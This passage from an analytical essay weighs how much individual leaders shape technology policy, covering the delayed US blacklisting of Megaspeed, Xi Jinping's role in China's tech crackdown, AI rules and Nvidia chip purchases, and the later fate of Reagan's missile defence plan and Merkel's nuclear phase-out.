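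According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents and the Singapore police inspected the company that June. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List for another 17 months.

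*Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 11 November 2026, gives the most detailed explanation for the delay. It relies on six unnamed sources who were briefed on the discussions or, in some cases, heard them. The sources said Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick had repeatedly delayed it.

In May, Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed employee whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. (The two are not related.) At a later meeting, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, pressed Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to act, but one source said that the two men "were refusing."

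On 5 November, Bessent reportedly confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, and Hegseth, Greer and Rubio sided with Bessent. Lutnick appeared to agree but said he needed to check with the president. That afternoon the group went to the Oval Office, where Trump phoned Elon Musk, who also supported the controls. Lutnick warned of a trade war with China, and Trump reportedly replied, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

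A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Caputo and Curi don't say which side their sources were on, and an official who had lost an argument to Lutnick would have had a reason to describe him as disobedient. Lutnick had also competed with Bessent for the job of treasury secretary before Trump's inauguration, according to Waldvogel and colleagues.

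The disagreement between the agencies is on the record. Bessent said publicly on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative's office had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). The claim that Trump gave three clear orders still depends mainly on anonymous sources.

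### Did Lutnick really have the power to refuse?

*Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying, "Commerce has the pen." In his view, only Commerce could impose the restrictions, according to *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) describes the committee that formally decides on listings. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, and a majority can add a company. The trade representative has no seat. If Commerce and Energy had both opposed the listing, State and Defense would have tied the vote on their own or won three to two with the Treasury's support. It is unclear whether anyone called a vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so a reluctant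 commerce secretary has many ways to delay.

Earlier presidents have had this problem too. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Lutnick's behaviour is unsurprising on Allison's account of bureaucratic politics, because his department promotes trade as well as controlling exports, he feared a trade war, and the other officials needed his department to act.

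Krasner's reply to Allison also applies, since Trump could have dismissed Lutnick. Instead, Trump took Lutnick to Asia on 16 November and told reporters he had no plans to replace him, AsiaOne reported. One official quoted by Axios said Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change the president's mind about the limits. If so, Lutnick may have believed he was following Trump's latest wishes, and the other officials may have mistaken a temporary approval for a final one.

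Career incentives probably affected the dispute too. A clash with China before the 3 November midterm elections could have hurt farmers and manufacturers in states that Republicans needed. That risk would have given Trump a reason to approve controls in principle and tolerate a delay. The third approval came two days after the vote, which fits this explanation, but the timing could equally reflect the approaching scandal at Nvidia. The approvals in May and August also suggest the election did not stop Trump from agreeing to act.

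A more consistently hawkish Republican would probably have listed Megaspeed soon after the May memo. Haley and DeSantis would also have had less reason to appoint Lutnick, who had raised money for Trump and helped run his transition. Lutnick seems to have caused the delay, but Trump chose him and kept him, so it is reasonable to count some of the delay as a leader effect, even if Trump never wanted it.

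### The rule of 16 November

President Trump personally announced the main change in US policy on AI chip sales to China in 2025. In April, his administration required Nvidia to get a license to sell its H20 chip there, which halted sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met with Trump, the company said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government receiving 25 percent of the revenue.

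The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. The limit is 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so

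12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips.

That is a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a new model, so the rule applies to far more than the largest data centres. BIS also began to require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale had 90 days to get a licence. The rule focused on rented computing and shipments through third countries, not on the direct H200 sales that Trump had approved.

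Commerce said in a statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's chip controls, told Waldvogel and colleagues that this suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line." Even so, the rule left much of its application to Commerce. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have wide discretion over which buyers needed extra safeguards.

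Trump sounded less certain than his government. On 16 November, he said of the dispute, "They both are acceptable but they are different views." He said one side wanted friendship with China and the other wanted a "blowup". BIS had just released a rule that appeared to decide the issue, but Trump told reporters that he understood both sides and would make a decision.

These remarks fit badly with the idea that Lutnick had ignored firm orders from Trump. More likely, the scandal and the other officials forced a decision that Trump was still reluctant to take responsibility for. He could also have been protecting his meeting with Xi, which took place three days later, on the day the rule came into force. He had used technology restrictions to put pressure on China before earlier meetings, as AsiaOne notes, but a negotiator who wanted pressure from the new rule would hardly have weakened it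 with such mild comments on the same day.

The rule looks less surprising in light of what came before it. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, despite many interruptions, and the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access. Most Republican presidents would probably have closed the loophole at some point, so the leader mainly affected the timing. The trend is much weaker evidence about direct sales, where Trump had moved towards looser controls.

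### Megaspeed's listing and the hearings

On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) linked Megaspeed's listing to the events at Nvidia. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

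After months of argument, the listing may have changed little. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, before BIS required it to. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule on rented chips would affect China much more than the listing of any single company. Because the decision was fairly small, the Megaspeed dispute alone is weak evidence of each official's influence.

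Koren also thought the scandal had discredited the case for selling to China, because Huang and Nvidia had been the main advocates of those sales. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the best-known supporter of chip sales, on the day BIS filed the Megaspeed listing. Trump had said publicly that he would not mind Huang's return, while Bessent had wanted an outsider. Huang now faced a more hostile Congress.

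In a statement to House committees on 1 December, Huang said he believed Nvidia had complied with export control laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang's position shifted during the 11-hour interview. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

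Both parties have since turned their attention to the administration. Meeks asked why it had not warned Nvidia about Megaspeed or vetted H200 licence applications carefully. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chair, Tim Scott, said that members of both parties were "of one mind" on the issue (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China and asked why the government had allowed them. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said in an interview that Lutnick had known of smuggling warnings and done nothing (Martínez and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal*).

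Scott's position helps in comparing Trump with other Republicans, because it suggests that the party would have supported a tougher policy. It would be stronger evidence if he and his colleagues had forced a change before the scandal, when opposing Trump's decisions was politically riskier.

Lutnick has agreed to testify, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026) gives the date as 17 December. Scott has ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of the letters in which BIS told companies they needed a licence. The most revealing records would be of what Trump told Lutnick in private after each approval. The delay from May to November was the president's decision if he told Lutnick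 to wait, but mostly Lutnick's if Trump kept asking for action and Lutnick kept putting him off. The second case would still leave unexplained why Trump tolerated the delay.

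## Whether concentrated power makes Xi's traits decisive

Howard Lutnick reportedly put off Trump's orders on Megaspeed for months and kept his job. A Chinese minister who delayed Xi Jinping's orders like that would take a much bigger risk. Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in October 2022 Xi filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, with allies. If leaders matter more when fewer people can stop them, as Byman and Pollack expect, Chinese policy should reflect Xi's beliefs closely, and more closely after 2022 than before.

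But a leader nobody can stop may still do what a rival would have done. Xi's most plausible rival was Li Keqiang, who became premier after many observers had expected him to succeed Hu Jintao. Xi also can't attend to everything, and ministries decide what he leaves to them. The party may constrain him too, since Jones and Olken found no effect on growth from autocrats in countries with political parties.

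### The halted Ant Group share sale

The best-known case of Xi's personal power over technology companies concerns Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Ant was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after raising about $35 billion in the largest share sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, attacked China's financial regulation at a conference in Shanghai. He accused state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality and called the international agreements on bank regulation a "club for the elderly" (Zhang, 2022, *Agility Over Stability*). On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in the regulatory environment (Chen and Frost, 2020, *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*).

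Nine days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale. Its sources were Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Malay Mail.

China's central bank had its own reasons to act. Banks supplied almost 98% of the loans that Ant arranged, so they would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted, and the central bank might then have to rescue the banks. The central bank was already drafting stricter rules for such companies in 2018, and it proposed to regulate Ant as a financial holding company weeks before the sale. On 31 October a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should follow similar rules. Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma’s stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, likewise argued that the government was doing more than punishing an outspoken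 billionaire.

Li Keqiang would have heard the same warnings from the central bank, and would probably have accepted tighter rules for Ant. It is much less clear that he would have stopped the company's share sale two days before trading began. If Xi made that decision, he probably influenced its timing and harshness more than the direction of financial regulation.

Even if Xi made a decision personally, it need not have come from a personal belief. In February 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ant's hidden shareholders included people linked to political families that might challenge Xi. Almost any leader would have disliked making potential rivals richer, so this motive would be a career incentive rather than a trait.

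The evidence that Xi decided is also thinner than the number of accounts suggests, because they all rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, which cited anonymous sources. Zhang uses it for what happened at the top. Na's *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun* relies on it too, and adds that it was unclear who had first proposed stopping the sale.

Many people had credited Xi before there was any evidence. On 4 November, eight days before the newspaper's report, Sagan (2020), in *Ant IPO stoppage shows China’s president is in charge, observers say*, was already summarising that view. Outsiders can't see the meetings where Chinese officials disagree, but they know who is at the top, so they tend to credit him with whatever happens. Some invented numbers show how little such credit proves. Suppose that Xi personally makes 30% of decisions of this kind. Observers credit him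 with 95% of the decisions he makes and 80% of those that other officials make. When observers credit him,

chance that Xi decided = 30% × 95% ÷ (30% × 95% + 70% × 80%) ≈ 34%.

The observers' opinion raises the probability by only four percentage points. Testimony from officials who took part in a decision should count for much more, although they may also have reasons to present it as Xi's own. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* criticises a related habit among China watchers, who enjoy explaining policy by the private interests and intrigues of senior leaders.

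### Agencies that hold back and then overshoot

The action against Ant grew into a campaign against China's large internet platforms. The table lists the campaign's main steps and who publicly took each one.

| Date | Step | Who acted in public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Suspension of Ant's listing | Shanghai Stock Exchange |
| December 2020 | Promise to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital" | Politburo |
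| April 2021 | Fine of about $2.8 billion for Alibaba | Market regulator |
| July 2021 | Investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after its New York listing | Internet regulator |
| July 2021 | Ban on for-profit tutoring in core school subjects | Party and government central offices |
| October 2021 | Fine of about $530 million for the delivery company Meituan | Market regulator |
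| April 2022 | Promise to complete the campaign and support platforms | Politburo |
| July 2023 | Fine of about $1 billion for Ant, which investors took as the end of its case | Central bank and other financial regulators |
| February 2025 | Meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma | Xi |

Xi's beliefs offer a plausible explanation for the choice of the platforms as targets. At the 2017 party congress, he said the party must lead everything. He has often warned against neglecting manufacturing, and in 2021 he promoted "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality. The platforms had made a few founders extremely rich, and they held data and audiences that the party wanted to control.

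Xi's traits don't explain the timing of the crackdown on platforms well. By November 2020 he had been in power for eight years, and the platforms had become giants during that period. In May 2020 the government was still promising them tolerant regulation in its annual report. His earlier career doesn't clearly point to a crackdown either. As party secretary of Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, from 2002 to 2007, he encouraged private business. It would be circular to infer that he was hostile to platforms from the crackdown and then use that hostility to explain it.

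Angela Zhang explains both the delay and the severity with what she calls the HAPPY model: the system is *hierarchical*, the top leaders are *adaptable*, the regulators *parochial* and the firms *pliant*, while the public has to *yelp* to be heard. Top leaders have great power but little specialised knowledge, so they leave most decisions to agencies. When leaders want growth and innovation, the agencies avoid measures that might get in the way and have little reason to report problems upwards. Companies lobby against change, and censorship muffles complaints from the public.

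Problems grow until the Chinese leadership notices a crisis and demands action. Each agency then tries to show its zeal and expand its powers, and the courts rarely stop them. In June 2021 an American judge dismissed two competition cases against Facebook, whereas Alibaba had thanked the Chinese regulator that fined it.

Zhang finds a similar pattern in the early response to Covid-19, when officials in Wuhan suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the central government imposed drastic measures. She traces such swings to the party's years of guerrilla warfare, long before Xi. Other governments were also becoming stricter with large technology companies at about the same time, which suggests that China would have tightened its rules under a different leader too. China differed in how suddenly it acted.

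Her account still allows for a leader effect. She thinks the centralisation of power under Xi may have made the swings worse, and that his anti-corruption campaign has made officials afraid to take the initiative. Under Li, more bad news might have reached the top. If so, Xi caused part of the overreaction without intending to, and an analyst who looked only for policies that matched his beliefs would miss it.

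### Why the campaign eased

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan attribute both the crackdown and the easing to the strength of China's economy and its leaders' confidence in its technology. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so the party could put control first. In 2022 growth fell to 3.1%, and in November the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The campaign had also wiped more than $1 trillion off technology companies' market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. In that article, Zhang says the campaign produced few benefits, if any, and strengthened the companies that were already dominant.

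Most of the easing came after October 2022, when Xi had more power than ever. If he had a lasting preference for control and concentrated power made it decisive, controls should have tightened. He surely wants growth too, so he may have been responding to bad economic news. But responding to unemployment much as other leaders would does not show an unusual trait.

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese policy since 2017 into four periods, and two conditions can be fitted to four periods quite easily. Confidence is also hard to measure separately from policy, and Xi's own confidence may matter most. Singer and Sheehan concede that the two conditions have pointed in opposite directions since early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones while the economy was still weak. Their explanation no longer gives a clear prediction.

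On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, among them Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Many observers took the meeting as the formal end of the campaign, but such meetings are a poor guide to what Xi will do later. He held one to reassure private businesses in November 2018, two years before the campaign began. By October 2025 the authorities had started another campaign against platforms, using hotels and restaurants as a testing ground. According to a commentary in Caixin Global (2026), it targets self-defeating competition and comes with a list of 49 prohibited practices. The list is much more specific than the 2021 orders, which may mean regulators have learned to intervene earlier.

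### How China writes its AI rules

Xi's power does not seem to have made his views decisive in the details of China's AI rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from the finished texts to find where their provisions came from. He found that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies had shaped them much more than the top leaders had. Xi set the general direction and could settle disputes, but did not appear to take part in writing specific AI rules.

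The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, began with a concern that any Chinese leader would probably have shared. The news app Toutiao let an algorithm choose its readers' stories, which weakened the party's control over what people read. In 2020 a magazine article that drew on Chinese sociologists' research described how delivery apps pushed their workers into danger. It caused a public outcry, and within about a year the regulator had added protection for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. That provision also suited Xi's campaign against inequality, but there is no sign that he asked for it. For a later set of rules, companies persuaded regulators to replace the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis".

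The rules on generative AI changed most between the draft and the final version. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the draft in April 2023 and the final version in July.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of services to the public, with no clear exemption for research | Exempts companies and institutes that don't offer their models to the public in mainland China |
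| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Banned output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |
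| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No amounts; refers to existing laws |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |
| Issued by | The internet regulator | The internet regulator and six other bodies |

No developer could have guaranteed that all its training data was true. Singer and Sheehan describe unprecedented pushback from scholars, who held meetings and published suggested changes, many of which the final text reflects. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final version directly after the internet regulator. In China, the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence, so the commission's position suggests that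 officials responsible for growth had gained a say.

The top leadership may have mattered too. On 28 April 2023, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for attention to both the development and the risks of general AI. Xi chairs the Politburo, and any official revising the draft would have noticed the statement. It could have given officials a reason to accept changes that scholars proposed. The public record doesn't show whether the scholars or the leadership mattered more, but a one-sentence instruction can't have determined who was exempt or how quickly companies had to retrain a model.

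The demand for political conformity survived every revision. A forecaster could have predicted it from the party's history without studying Xi, because his predecessors also censored the internet. In a separate article, Sheehan argues that China's AI rules matter even if Xi can ignore them. Xi could probably overrule any of them, but companies have to follow them until he does.

### Whether to buy Nvidia's chips

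Beijing's decisions about American chips in 2025 and 2026 are a harder test, because Xi has often stated his views on the choice involved. On 25 April 2025, about two weeks after the United States restricted the H20, he told a Politburo study session that China should achieve self-reliance in AI and make breakthroughs in advanced chips. When American sales became legal again that summer, Chinese regulators discouraged them. The Financial Times reported that this pressure increased after Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark that unnamed senior leaders found insulting. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

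China's AI companies wanted to keep buying Nvidia's chips. Many of their tools depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving a project to Huawei's chips could add at least 50% to its time and cost, according to a researcher's estimate in *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). Domestic chipmakers had the opposite interest, because they had more of the market to themselves when the government kept Nvidia's chips out.

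The government eventually gave each side part of what it wanted. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, the TikTok owner ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200 chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the total might be below 200,000, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts at less than half of what companies had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called the arrangement a middle-ground solution that would ease a shortage while domestic chipmakers caught up.

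Deliveries were small. In mid-July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and the internet company Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. That left the companies dependent on foreign data centres, which the American rule of 16 November made harder to use. By 18 November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, even though Washington still permitted some sales (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China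 Despite US Approval*).

Very little is known about Xi's part in these decisions. When Trump announced the H200 offer in December 2025, he wrote that Xi had "responded positively", yet Chinese officials held up the chips for months. Perhaps Trump mistook politeness for agreement, or Xi liked the offer but not the purchases, or Xi left the matter to ministries that disagreed with one another. None of the main reports on the July approvals identifies who made the final decision.

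Xi's personality isn't needed to explain the outcome. Any Chinese leader would have faced a shortage of chips and a supplier whose government might cut China off again. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarises an analysis by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, which describes Beijing as torn between these two concerns. Either bargaining between ministries or a single cautious person weighing both sides would be expected to produce a small quota with conditions. Xi's statements on self-reliance helped to predict that Beijing would limit its purchases, but so did four decades of Chinese policy.

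Beijing's response to the American rule of 16 November shows how easily a decision is attributed to the leader. The Commerce Ministry protested, but on 24 November it extended a pause in its restrictions on exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States. The headline of the Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits Xi with this restraint. The article quotes a researcher at the ministry, a Chinese scholar and a former CIA official, but none of them describes Xi making the decision. It does give a good reason why he might want calm, since he is expected to seek a fourth term at a party congress in 2027 and was still purging senior officials. But that is a career incentive rather than a personal trait, and Li Keqiang, had he been leader, would have had a similar one before a party congress.

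### Engineers in the leadership

Xi studied chemical engineering, and he has promoted many officials with technical backgrounds. At the 2022 party congress, Yuan Jiajun, who had helped run China's crewed space programme, and Zhang Guoqing, a former head of the arms manufacturer Norinco, joined the Politburo. The political scientist Cheng Li found that officials with expertise in science and technology held almost 40% of the full seats on the new Central Committee, up from less than 18% in 2017, according to the Wall Street Journal. These promotions do not by themselves show that China invests heavily in chips and AI because engineers run it.

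The dates don't strongly support the idea that officials' technical training shaped the policy. Xi's government created its chip fund in 2014, adopted the manufacturing plan Made in China 2025 in 2015 and published its national AI plan in 2017, all before the big increase in technical officials. The party seems to have chosen these officials to suit its policy, more than their training shaped it. It wanted rockets, reactors and chips, so it had good reason to promote people who had managed such projects.

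Earlier leaderships also fit the theory poorly. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee had trained in engineering or geology, largely because the Chinese universities of their youth stressed technical subjects. When Xi took over in 2012, only two of the seven members were engineers, yet spending on chips soon rose sharply. Deng Xiaoping, who approved the 863 Programme, had no engineering degree.

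Xi's training is weak evidence of a technical outlook. He entered Tsinghua University in 1975, when students were admitted by political recommendation instead of an entrance examination, and he never worked as an engineer. After university he became a secretary to a senior defence official, and his doctorate is in law.

Technical officials could still affect policy now that they hold senior posts. People who built spacecraft inside state companies may put too much faith in large state projects, or may be better at spotting a fraudulent chip factory. To find out, researchers would need to compare officials with and without technical training in similar posts, preferably where the party had appointed them for reasons unrelated to that training. Such cases are hard to find at the top, because Xi's government chose many of these officials for their experience with technology. They also owe him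 their promotions, which gives them a reason to support his technology policy whatever they studied.

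## Whether a leader's technology decisions last

Xi Jinping is still in office, so nobody can know which of his technology policies will outlast him. It is easier to tell what lasted from four decisions by leaders who have left office: Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, Angela Merkel's decision to close Germany's nuclear power plants, Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit and institute, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

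A leader's policy can last because the leader made it hard to undo, or because the next leader wanted much the same thing. Its survival is good evidence of the original leader's influence only in the first case.

### Reagan's plan for missile defence

In his televised *Address on Defense* (1983), Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Since the 1960s the United States had relied on *mutual assured destruction*, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The research programme that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

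Reagan's interest in missile defence began long before his presidency. In a memoir excerpt published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, his secretary of state, George Shultz, traces it to a 1967 briefing by the physicist Edward Teller. In 1979 Reagan visited the underground command centre that tracked incoming missiles, and was disturbed to hear that the United States could do nothing to stop one.

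Very few officials knew Reagan was about to turn this belief into policy. The dates below come mainly from Shultz and from Gil Rye, an NSC staff member who described the preparations in SpaceNews.

| Date in 1983 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, recommend research on missile defence to Reagan over lunch. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and two NSC officials attend |
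| 12 February | Reagan gives Shultz a first hint |
| Mid-March | Reagan decides to announce the plan in a speech on the defence budget. A few NSC staff draft the text |
| 18 or 19 March | The president's science adviser, George Keyworth, sees the draft |
| The last days before the speech | Shultz and Weinberger learn what Reagan will announce |
| 23 March | Reagan gives the speech |

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Reagan had avoided the normal channels because he expected the government's own experts to reject the proposal, and that nobody had asked the Joint Chiefs for advice on the speech. The chiefs had discussed the subject with him, though, since Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 11 February that "a super idea" had come out of their lunch. The two accounts are compatible if the chiefs recommended research and later learned that the president would announce it in much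 grander terms, which is how Shultz remembered it.

An ordinary review would probably have produced something more modest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) reports that Pentagon analysts dismissed an earlier private proposal for armed satellites as "unencumbered by practical engineering considerations or the laws of physics." A White House science panel was lukewarm. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, there was no real policy debate before the speech. An American official told ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories, that the speech came as a total surprise to those working on the issue. This is a very clear leader effect, because few other presidents would have announced such a goal against the likely advice of their own experts.

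SDI lost its original purpose within a decade. The Pentagon gave the programme its own organisation in April 1984, and its first director, James Abrahamson, soon presented it as an addition to deterrence, not a replacement. Congress cut its funding and blocked tests that would have broken the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Reagan never gave it up. At a summit in Iceland in 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish strategic ballistic missiles, but Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory in return.

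George H. W. Bush, Reagan's closest rival for the Republican nomination in 1980, redirected the programme in 1991 towards defending against smaller attacks, including attacks on troops abroad. Bill Clinton's administration renamed it in 1993, moved it down the Pentagon hierarchy and cancelled its plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so a programme designed to counter it would have shrunk under almost any president.

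Missile defence recovered when a new threat appeared. North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998, and the following year Congress passed a law making a limited national missile defence official policy. George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002 and put interceptors in Alaska and California. In 2025 Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger system that would put interceptors in space, as Reagan had planned. Trump said it would finish the job Reagan had started. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* bill includes $9.4 billion for it.

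Reagan's personal contribution is hard to measure. The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI, but Abrahamson and the programme's last director, Henry Cooper, thought the Pentagon would have spent much of this on the same technologies anyway. Research on missile defence had begun in the 1950s. Today's ground-based interceptors owe something to SDI, as Rye argues, but North Korea's missiles better explain why later presidents built them.

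### Merkel's nuclear reversal

Merkel inherited a law that was already closing Germany's nuclear plants. In 2002 Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, which would have closed the last of them in about 2022. Merkel opposed the phase-out, saying in 2006 that she would always consider it "absurd" to shut down safe plants that emitted no carbon dioxide, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*. Her Christian Democrats promised in the 2009 election to overturn it, and in late 2010 her new coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

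An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and the next day she and the affected states agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months. An eighth was already offline. On 30 June the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep all eight closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit.

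Merkel's scientific training alone can't explain the reversal, though some observers have seen it as a scientist's response to new evidence. She already had her doctorate in quantum chemistry when she extended the reactors' lives a few months earlier. The technical evidence didn't clearly require the reversal either. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. Merkel said she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she did not believe such an accident would happen in a highly developed country, and that the accident in Japan had proved her wrong. This is a coherent reason, but a chancellor with no scientific training could have given it too.

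A more obvious motive was the 27 March election in Baden-Württemberg, a wealthy state her party had governed since 1953. *Balance of power* by Stützle (2011) describes how people who had already voted by post asked to change their votes as the nuclear debate took over the campaign. According to PRI (2011), Economy Minister Rainer Brüderle privately told business leaders that the suspension was a political ploy, and a newspaper obtained the minutes. The Christian Democrats lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens.

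Merkel made the closures permanent after losing that election, when she could have let the reactors restart at the end of the three months, which suggests that the election wasn't her only concern. But she still had a national election to fight in 2013, and most Germans agreed with the change. In a poll taken in February 2011, before the accident, 76% were strongly or somewhat opposed to nuclear power (University of Texas at Austin, 2014). The extension had been unpopular from the start, and Fukushima made it much harder to defend. Even Stefan Mappus, the state premier who was about to lose his job and had been one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, accepted the closure of two reactors in his state.

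Britain kept its reactors after the Fukushima accident. Its energy secretary, Chris Huhne, was a Liberal Democrat who had once called nuclear power a failed technology. The chief nuclear inspector reviewed British safety at his request and found no reason to restrict the plants. In July 2011 the House of Commons approved a policy that named sites for new ones. Huhne's doubts had little effect because his coalition had agreed to allow new plants and both larger parties supported them. The accident gave both the British and German governments a reason to reconsider nuclear power, but only Merkel's faced strong political pressure to close reactors. Germany's Greens were competing for the leadership of a major state, while Britain's had one member of parliament. The comparison doesn't isolate Merkel's own influence, because the two countries also differed in public opinion and electoral system.

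A Social Democratic chancellor would almost certainly have kept the 2002 law. Most of the eight reactors that closed in 2011 would then have closed by about 2012, and the last ones at about the same time as under Merkel's law. The 2010 extension and the 2011 reversal largely cancelled each other out over a decade. DW reports that the energy companies sued and that agreeing on compensation of about €2.4 billion took nearly ten more years.

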